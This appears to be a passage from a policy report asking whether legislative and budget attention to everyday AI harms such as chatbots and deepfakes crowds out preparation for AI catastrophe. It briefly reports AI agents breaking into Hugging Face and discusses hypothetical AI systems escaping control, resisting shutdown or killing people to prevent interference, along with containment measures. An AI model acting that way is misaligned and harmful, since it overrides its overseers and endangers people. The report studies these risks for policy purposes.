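| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance, and the adjusted figures allow for this.

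The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Any distraction effect on individuals therefore seems small, at least just after they read a few headlines.

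But participants could raise every rating at once, while a legislature can't add days to its session so freely. The experiments did not measure budgets, staff or committee time, and five headlines are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, accepts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

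The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue more broadly that people should generally assume claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false. That is plausible for public opinion, since someone who distrusts AI companies because of one danger may be more willing to listen to warnings about another. It is less plausible for staff time, because work on one danger can take hours away from others, as health departments found during the 2003 smallpox campaign.

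Expert opinion doesn't settle which AI harm should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent, centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so experts chose even the leading concern only about twice as often as chance would predict. Without a clear priority from experts, legislators' choices depend more on lawsuits, lobbying and news coverage.

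### What US states have legislated about

The best record of which AI harms get attention comes from US state legislatures, because Congress has passed only narrow laws on AI. Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills, while *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159.

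Deepfakes account for 67 of the 144 laws, or almost half. Other subjects are easier to compare in a narrower count of 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) puts 9.6 per cent of these under employment, 3.8 per cent under chatbots and 2.9 per cent under frontier models. Another 5.4 per cent come under "AI safety", a category that includes safety testing and whistleblower protection and so isn't confined to catastrophe. The count leaves out changes to criminal law, which is probably why deepfakes have no category of their own.

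In 2026, state lawmakers turned their attention to chatbots. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) counts fewer laws over the same six months but also puts chatbots and children among the most urgent subjects.

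| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 laws | 188 bills by March |
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws | More than 100 bills and 14 laws by July |
| Employment | About 10% of the bills in the narrower count | No comparable count |
| Frontier models | 2 laws | 1 law by late October |

The deepfake figure for 2026 comes from the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank. It also reports 22 chatbot bills, far fewer than the nearly 100 in Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The foundation's count was early, which explains some of the gap, and a narrower definition may explain the rest. The ranking of subjects also depends on who counts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation* (2026) says that health care dominated the 2026 sessions, but the firm sorts AI laws into only three groups, and health care is one of them.

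### Whether everyday harms have pushed catastrophe out

Laws on frontier models are a small and falling share of the total, with two of the 150 or so passed in 2025 and one in 2026. But the number of frontier proposals doesn't seem to have fallen, so the smaller share doesn't show that other AI harms have displaced catastrophe. In the narrower count for 2025, about six of 210 bills (2.9 per cent) concerned frontier models. For 2026, Brennen refers to "a handful" of states with similar bills, while IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports frontier bills under consideration in at least a dozen. Chatbot bills grew much faster, from about eight to about 100, but frontier bills didn't visibly decline as a result.

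Frontier bills also became law at a higher rate in 2025. Two of about six did, compared with about one in ten of all the bills in that count, but six bills are too few to support a general claim.

The number of laws is also a poor measure of protection. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a law in one large state can cover most of them. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a summary by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier law after opposing similar efforts. OpenAI described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few big states in effect set the national standard. A regulated company's endorsement can be a sign that the rules are sensible or that they are cheap to follow, and both may be true here.

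Chatbot laws may protect fewer people than their number suggests. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had heavily influenced the drafting of many state bills. Some of the bills that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots from their requirements. Other laws are very strict. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support.

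Discrimination by algorithms, an everyday harm, is the subject that has clearly lost ground. In 2025 states introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against it and passed none. Colorado had enacted a broad law in 2024 requiring companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems and take reasonable care. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with rules mostly about notice and disclosure.

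Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues attribute the shift away from discrimination partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law. So federal politics explains the shift better than competition from chatbots or extinction does. A single "everyday harms" category would hide the shift, because the rise in chatbot laws would offset the missing discrimination laws.

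### Why chatbots rose so quickly

Chatbot harms have identifiable victims whose families can sue and lobby, while nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter died by suicide in 2023 after using chatbots made by Character.AI, and Montoya went to Colorado lawmakers to help design safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) links legislators' interest to court cases and well-known incidents.

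Federal policy pointed states in the same direction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, but he said states should remain free to regulate child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks this may have made those subjects safer for states to take up, although both would have drawn attention anyway. Of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws, Republicans controlled eight and Democrats six.

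Everyday harms also seem to make better campaign material. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see their own lives in such stories. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people.

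This advice could backfire on campaigners whose real concern is catastrophe. A voter persuaded by a message about lonely teenagers will probably support a law on companion chatbots. That law might require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, but this would do nothing to contain a model that has escaped its developer's control. The campaign would still help if it built general support for regulating AI companies, but a message test can't show whether support for a chatbot law would extend to laws aimed at catastrophe.

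### Summits and government institutes

International summits on AI have moved away from catastrophe. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accept that it emphasised existential risk but consider this normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

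These later hosts gave more attention to investment, public services and economic development. In Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. So catastrophe lost its leading place mostly to the hoped-for benefits of AI. It's much less clear that victims of fraud or discrimination gained from the change.

Government institutes shifted their focus towards severe threats in the same period. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would study serious risks, such as AI's use to help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a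 focus on "demonstrable" risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Neither change simply favored catastrophe over everyday harms. The British institute dropped bias but kept fraud, which is at least as common. Most of its remaining subjects involve a criminal or hostile state. An AI system that escapes control without anyone intending it fits less easily under a security label, and in Washington the word "demonstrable" could exclude it altogether. The White House's national strategy on disasters rules out "speculative" scenarios, which poses a similar problem for catastrophes without precedent.

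### The missing figures on money

No public accounts break down government spending on AI risks, or staff and committee time, by type of harm, so AI has no equivalent of GAO's table of terrorism and all-hazards grants. The $25.2 billion that went into generative AI was for building it, and the figure does not measure spending on making it safe.

Counts of laws don't show how money and staff are divided among AI harms. Suppose a state passes ten chatbot laws that each need two officials to enforce, and one frontier law that needs 30. Chatbots would account for ten of the 11 laws but only 20 of the 50 officials. The real proportions could be quite different, and a legislature can also pass a law without paying anyone to enforce it.

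Nobody can show that one kind of AI harm has displaced another in a budget without spending figures. A claim of misallocation would also need an estimate of the harm avoided. Both sides of the distraction debate lack this evidence, including those who confidently deny any distraction.

### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents followed. Legislators could see that this attack had happened, unlike most of the AI catastrophes people fear. The breach was therefore a possible focusing event for loss-of-control risks, which had so far led to few laws.

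Several important measures came before the breach and can't be credited to it. Illinois legislators had already passed their frontier bill. On 4 June a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) adds that a recent presidential order had adopted a voluntary safety standard for such models. According to Brennen, the administration had also already restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

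Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July, so few could have responded in 2026. California's was an exception. It passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August, and Newsom signed many of them in September.

Those laws were mostly about everyday harms. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes one that requires human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Another, Adam's Law, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child. California also passed bills on auditing AI more generally, which could help against loss of control, but legislators had proposed at least one of them, SB 813, in 2025. In late October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California,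 New York and Illinois as states with frontier laws.

The closest thing to a direct response came from Virginia, where the governor, who could act without waiting for the legislature, ordered a statewide plan for cyber threats from AI, including AI systems that improve themselves and build their own successors. Blank Rome reports in its November issue that the state will hold briefings on AI risks at least quarterly and a tabletop exercise at least once a year. Virginia's AI Task Force will also ask companies for the confidential reports they have given to regulators in New York and Europe. The directive adds AI-related cybersecurity to the state's general readiness framework, so Virginia is treating it as one more hazard to plan for. Blank Rome also reports in that issue that New York's governor had signed another law on chatbots and children.

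Companies made voluntary commitments. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight. A promise made under public pressure can change a company's behaviour quickly, but the company can drop it once public attention moves elsewhere.

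The November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, raised the political importance of AI but didn't show which harms voters had in mind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll combined the two subjects, someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of rogue agents could have given the same answer. States had passed 28 laws on data centres in the first half of the year, before the breach, many of them about energy costs or local control.

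Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips, data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses and social media platforms. If they pursue all of these, the breach will compete for hearing time with subjects that have little to do with loss of control. No published figures show that any government has moved money towards loss-of-control risks since July.

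Congress has not decided whether one body should compare these dangers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, one committee could take up chatbots and children while another takes up cyberattacks by AI agents, and neither would have to decide which deserves more of Congress's time.

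## How far the emergency and health precedents apply to AI

A single congressional panel on AI would have to weigh harms from chatbots against loss of control, much as DHS had to weigh hurricanes against terrorism. The emergency and health cases are only a rough guide to how the panel would do this. Most of the differences between AI and those fields make it more likely that attention to AI catastrophe would be diluted, though the verdicts in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

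| Feature | Emergency and health cases | AI | Dilution of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threat gained | After 2001, mostly terrorism, anthrax and smallpox | In state laws, mostly deepfakes and chatbots | More likely |
| Whether the worst case had occurred | Sometimes | Never | More likely |
| Feedback from frequent events | Regular for floods and fires | Regular for everyday harms only | More likely |
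| One pooled budget | Yes for the stockpile, no for the grants | None known | Less likely for money, no different for attention |
| Concentration | One main supplier, which the government paid | A few developers, which governments regulate | More likely for costly measures |
| Prevention or response | Most sharing was in response | Prevention may matter more | More likely, and more harmful |

### Fear, and threats without a precedent

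Terrorism's rise as a policy priority after 2001 is weak evidence that a shared agenda would favour AI catastrophe, even though both are rare and frightening. Terrorism preparedness gained money, but planning for catastrophes gained little. In 2003, FEMA could not get $4.5 million for catastrophe plans, while terrorism grants ran to billions. Terrorism also became a priority after an attack that everyone had seen. In state legislatures, harm to children from chatbots has prompted action on AI more than any incident involving loss of control.

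A threat can get on the agenda without a precedent. Civil defence planners spent decades preparing for a nuclear attack on the United States that never came, and HHS bought smallpox vaccine without a smallpox attack. But officials knew what each could do, because nuclear weapons had destroyed two Japanese cities and smallpox had killed people for centuries. Nobody has seen an AI system cause mass death or take lasting control.

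Some governments' rules for assessing risk exclude threats like an AI catastrophe. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The country's risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible sudden emergency. In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise a draft government briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on familiar local ones. The draft left out nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics. A broad list of hazards can therefore still omit catastrophes.

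Governments can choose to class AI security incidents with natural disasters, as China does. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued against waiting for a precedent. He said economists usually study shocks that allow recovery, such as recessions and floods, but nobody recovers from extinction. That is a good argument for preparing early, but budget officials still have no past losses on which to base an estimate.

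### Learning from frequent events

Local emergency departments kept planning for every hazard partly because fires and floods regularly exposed what they had neglected. On a shared AI agenda, most of that feedback would come from everyday harms. A regulator can count fraud complaints before and after a new rule, but it can't show that a containment exercise prevented a catastrophe. An official who has to defend a budget every year therefore has a reason to move money from catastrophe preparedness to fraud prevention.

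*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people deplete a shared resource, but societies can learn from experience to act together. Wiener's "uncommons" are rare catastrophic risks, which people tend to misjudge and neglect.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. To coordinate, nuclear regulators use a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, health authorities have deadlines for reporting outbreaks, and US agencies regularly convene the operators of essential services. Organisations in these fields built trust over decades of practice. Mengesha argues that AI developers and governments can't rely on the same process, because AI failures could be too severe and too fast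 for people to learn by doing. They would have to prepare before the kind of event that usually prompts preparation.

This argument applies only to AI catastrophe, since regulators can still learn how to regulate chatbots by trial and error. A body responsible for both could get steadily better at handling everyday harms while making no progress on catastrophe. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach provide some feedback on loss of control, but only from systems that people managed to stop.

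A lack of feedback can also protect an established programme, because nobody can prove that the programme is unnecessary. This may have happened with the terrorism grants. The lack of feedback probably does the most harm to work on preventing AI catastrophe while that work has no lasting programme of its own.

### Budgets and developers

No government is known to have put all its spending on AI harms into one budget, so extra money to address chatbot harms need not come from work on catastrophe. This makes dilution of catastrophe funding less likely than in a pooled fund like the stockpile's. But to be protected this way, AI catastrophe would need a decision to reserve money for it, like the one Congress made for terrorism. Separate budgets also don't reduce competition for committee time or for the few officials who understand advanced models.

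Supplier concentration helped preparation for the feared threats in the stockpile, because the government bought anthrax and smallpox products partly to keep its main supplier in production. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, but preventing a catastrophe would mostly cost them money rather than earn them money. Mengesha notes that the benefits of preparing for failures are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever has to delay a model, limit its use or pay for standby capacity.

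Developers therefore have good reason to resist expensive measures against catastrophe, which makes those measures more likely to be watered down. They have less reason to resist cheap ones, such as publishing a safety plan. If governments began paying outside firms to test models or build containment systems, those firms could become the kind of sponsor that anthrax preparedness had. They would also have an interest in keeping their contracts after the need had changed.

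### When there may be no time to respond

Emergency managers save most by sharing preparations for response. AI catastrophe can benefit from those preparations only if someone has time to respond.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so the probability is

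p = c × g × e

If c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, then the probability of extinction, p, is c × g × e. If c is 10 per cent, g is 90 per cent and e is 50 per cent, p is 4.5 per cent. Halving any of the three halves p, so planners should look for the one that is easiest to halve. A probability close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve, and small cuts to it achieve little. Reducing g by five percentage points, from 90 to 85 per cent, lowers p only to 4.25 per cent, while reducing c by the same amount, from 10 to 5 per cent, lowers p to 2.25 per cent.

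One of their examples, which they call speculative, is an AI system that rapidly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering. Such a system could become powerful in very few steps and anticipate people's plans for survival. On those assumptions, g and e would both be high and hard to reduce. Most of the money should then go to prevention, where preparing for other hazards helps least. Dilution would do more harm in that case, and would probably be more likely, since voters tend to reward relief rather than preparedness.

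Other AI catastrophes might leave more time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. Some of the recoverable cases would be accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise. For these he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the ones that halt stock trading. If an AI system deliberately resisted control, he recommends that governments take increasingly drastic steps, from isolating parts of a network to shutting down data centres and, at worst, the power supply.

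A government is more likely to take the most drastic of these steps, such as ordering a long power cut, if it can keep people fed and supplied with medicine. Food reserves and backup power bought for storms could therefore also help to contain an AI system. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* makes a similar case for general disaster preparedness as a backup when prevention fails.

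Gruetzemacher still wants dedicated planning for loss of control of AI. Food reserves would not help find dormant copies of a system, which could restart when the power came back. He also thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true, but FEMA cancelled BRIC, its programme for reducing disaster damage, and revived it only after a court order.

### If attention goes to whatever is vivid and has a sponsor

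One reading of the precedents is that a broad agenda favours whichever threat is vivid and has a strong sponsor at the time, as terrorism did in 2002 and chatbots did in 2026. The top priority could then change from one year to the next, from catastrophe after a serious escape by an AI agent to child safety after a scandal involving children.

If this is right, a threat's average share of the budget is a poor guide to how well an agency prepares for it. Suppose an AI agency has 40 units of money a year and spends 4 on catastrophe in most years, but 24 in the one year of each decade that follows a frightening incident. That averages 6 a year. A steady 6 could support a permanent team. A sudden 24 followed by 4 probably could not, because experienced staff are hard to hire quickly and many would leave after the cut. The stockpile had a similar problem with masks. Officials made no large purchases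 of them in the years between the fading of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and the start of COVID-19, so stocks were low when the new virus arrived.

People on either side of the AI debate would therefore have reason to seek a guaranteed minimum of funding before the next incident, like the share of homeland security grants that Congress reserved in 2007 for police work against terrorism. But reserved money is hard to move when the risks change.

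This reading also fits almost any outcome, because an observer can always decide afterwards that the threat that won funding was the vivid one. A fair test would measure news coverage and lobbying before a budget is set, then check whether they predicted it better than estimates of harm did.

### A budget test

A broad agenda can spend a small share on catastrophe and still do more about it than a narrow one, if the broad agenda is large enough. Let N be the budget of a narrow agenda that spends everything on catastrophe. A broad agenda has budget B and spends a share b of it on catastrophe. The rest goes to everyday harms, and each dollar of that is worth s dollars of direct spending on catastrophe. Catastrophe gains from the broad agenda when

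B × (b + s(1 − b)) > N

Suppose, purely for illustration, that N is 10, B is 40 and b is 0.1. The broad agenda then spends 4 on catastrophe and 36 on everyday harms. If s is 0.1, the 36 is worth 3.6 to work on catastrophe, for a total of 7.6, which is less than N. If s is 0.2, the 36 is worth 7.2, and the total of 11.2 is more than N. The two agendas are equal when s is about 0.17.

The next table gives the value of s at which the broad agenda breaks even, keeping N at 10.

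| Share spent on catastrophe | B = 20 | B = 40 | B = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.06 | Gains at any s |

If the budget is 20 and the share is 10 per cent, doubling the budget reduces the necessary overlap far more than doubling the share does. Someone who wants to protect work on catastrophe should therefore ask how much new money a broad agenda would attract, as well as how it would be divided.

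Nobody has measured s for AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes would be better placed to respond to an extinction-level threat. A foresight brief by the Government of Canada (2023) reports a related argument, that neglecting present problems could damage the institutions people will need later, and the opposing view that most familiar existential risks are too unlikely or distant to justify large sums. The arguments for overlap suggest that s is above zero, but they don't show whether it is 0.1 or 0.2. They also concern problems such as pandemics and climate change, which are very different from chatbot complaints.

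The value of s may also depend on b. If containment is essential and 4 is too little to build it, the other 36 may give almost no protection against catastrophe. It could even do harm by employing engineers who would otherwise work on containment.

The formula also assumes that the narrow agenda would be funded. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of funding and the broad agenda has a 90 per cent chance, then with s at 0.1 the expected values are 5 for the narrow agenda and 6.8 for the broad one, making the broad agenda the better choice. If nobody would fund a narrow agenda, any broad one that does some good against catastrophe is an improvement.

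Delay can reverse the result in the other direction. With s at 0.2, the broad agenda is worth 11.2 a year and the narrow agenda is worth 10. But if legislators need three more years to agree on the broad agenda, it provides 78 over a decade, compared with 100 for the narrow one. The delay would matter even more if the danger were greatest during those three years.

Political reach is harder to quantify. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) worked for 18 months with the Future of Life Institute to bring together people concerned with AI's effects on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber operations and the military. At the closing event, FAS honoured Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who have long worked together on online child safety. An alliance between child safety and catastrophic risk could win votes that neither could win alone. It could also help pass laws, which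 the formula doesn't count. But partners who join because of child safety will expect some of the money, so a larger B may come with a smaller b.

Finally, the formula counts only what is spent on catastrophe. The 36 spent on everyday harms also has value, so a government could reasonably choose the broad agenda even if that meant spending less on catastrophe.

### Grouping AI with other catastrophes

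A broad agenda could also leave out everyday harms and combine AI catastrophe with nuclear war, pandemics and other global dangers. Sepasspour made the case for this in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), drawing on experience in the Australian government. The main argument, which comes from emergency management, is that different catastrophes often call for similar responses, so governments can prepare for them more cheaply and effectively together.

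Sepasspour proposes two kinds of policy. Overarching policy deals with all global catastrophic risks as a set, for instance through one national risk assessment or warning system. Cross-cutting policy deals with a subject that affects several of them, such as infrastructure or health care. A later essay, *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* (Sepasspour and Tee, 2024), describes nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies as forming a combined level of risk. That is a reason to assess these risks together, but they may still need different remedies.

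The United States has already tried an overarching policy. A 2022 law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA's administrator to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The resulting report by RAND (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* also covers different hazards together and emphasises climate change and AI among those that could lead to global catastrophe. Officials can use such studies to compare threats, but the studies don't reallocate funding.

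If six catastrophic risks shared a budget of 40 equally, AI would receive about 6.7, and the broad agenda would need an s of only 0.1 to break even. On those numbers, AI catastrophe would do better sharing an agenda with other catastrophic risks, such as supervolcanoes, than with everyday AI harms. But an agenda without everyday harms has few current victims to campaign for it, so a budget of 40 would be harder to get. Sepasspour co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that promotes all-hazards policy for catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' charitable donations, says its $550,000 grant for the launch met an urgent funding gap.

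Threats can also crowd one another out on an agenda limited to catastrophes. Founders Pledge lists grants of $2.5 million for a Carnegie Endowment project called Averting Armageddon and $200,000 for US–China dialogues on nuclear strategy. Work on everyday chatbot harms is unlikely to compete with work on AI catastrophe for money from a fund like this, but work on nuclear weapons and pandemics can. Both fields have longer histories and more established experts than AI catastrophe.

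The efficiency argument is weaker for prevention, since a system for deflecting asteroids does not help control an AI model. Even resilience involves conflicting needs. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency often help, but even Australia, which did well across the widest range of scenarios, would need continued trade and cooperation. The review covered large cyberattacks but not loss of control of AI.

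Governments can borrow methods from emergency management without merging the agendas for AI catastrophe and everyday AI harms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies emergency planning to a single AI hazard, loss of control. It also recommends stronger safety cultures and designing systems to be secure from the start, which are mostly preventive measures.

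Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for different AI scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Registry staff would then look for gaps. For example, a developer might count on a cloud company to shut down an escaped model, while the cloud company's plan contains no such step. The scenarios could include psychological harm to vulnerable users as well as escaped models, so the registry could cover both everyday and catastrophic harms without pooling their budgets.

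The choice of scenarios could still tilt the registry towards one threat, as DHS's planning scenarios tilted towards terrorism. Mengesha would have an independent panel with rotating members choose them. Getting companies to file honest plans may be harder, because a company that stays vague keeps more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He suggests requiring companies to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.
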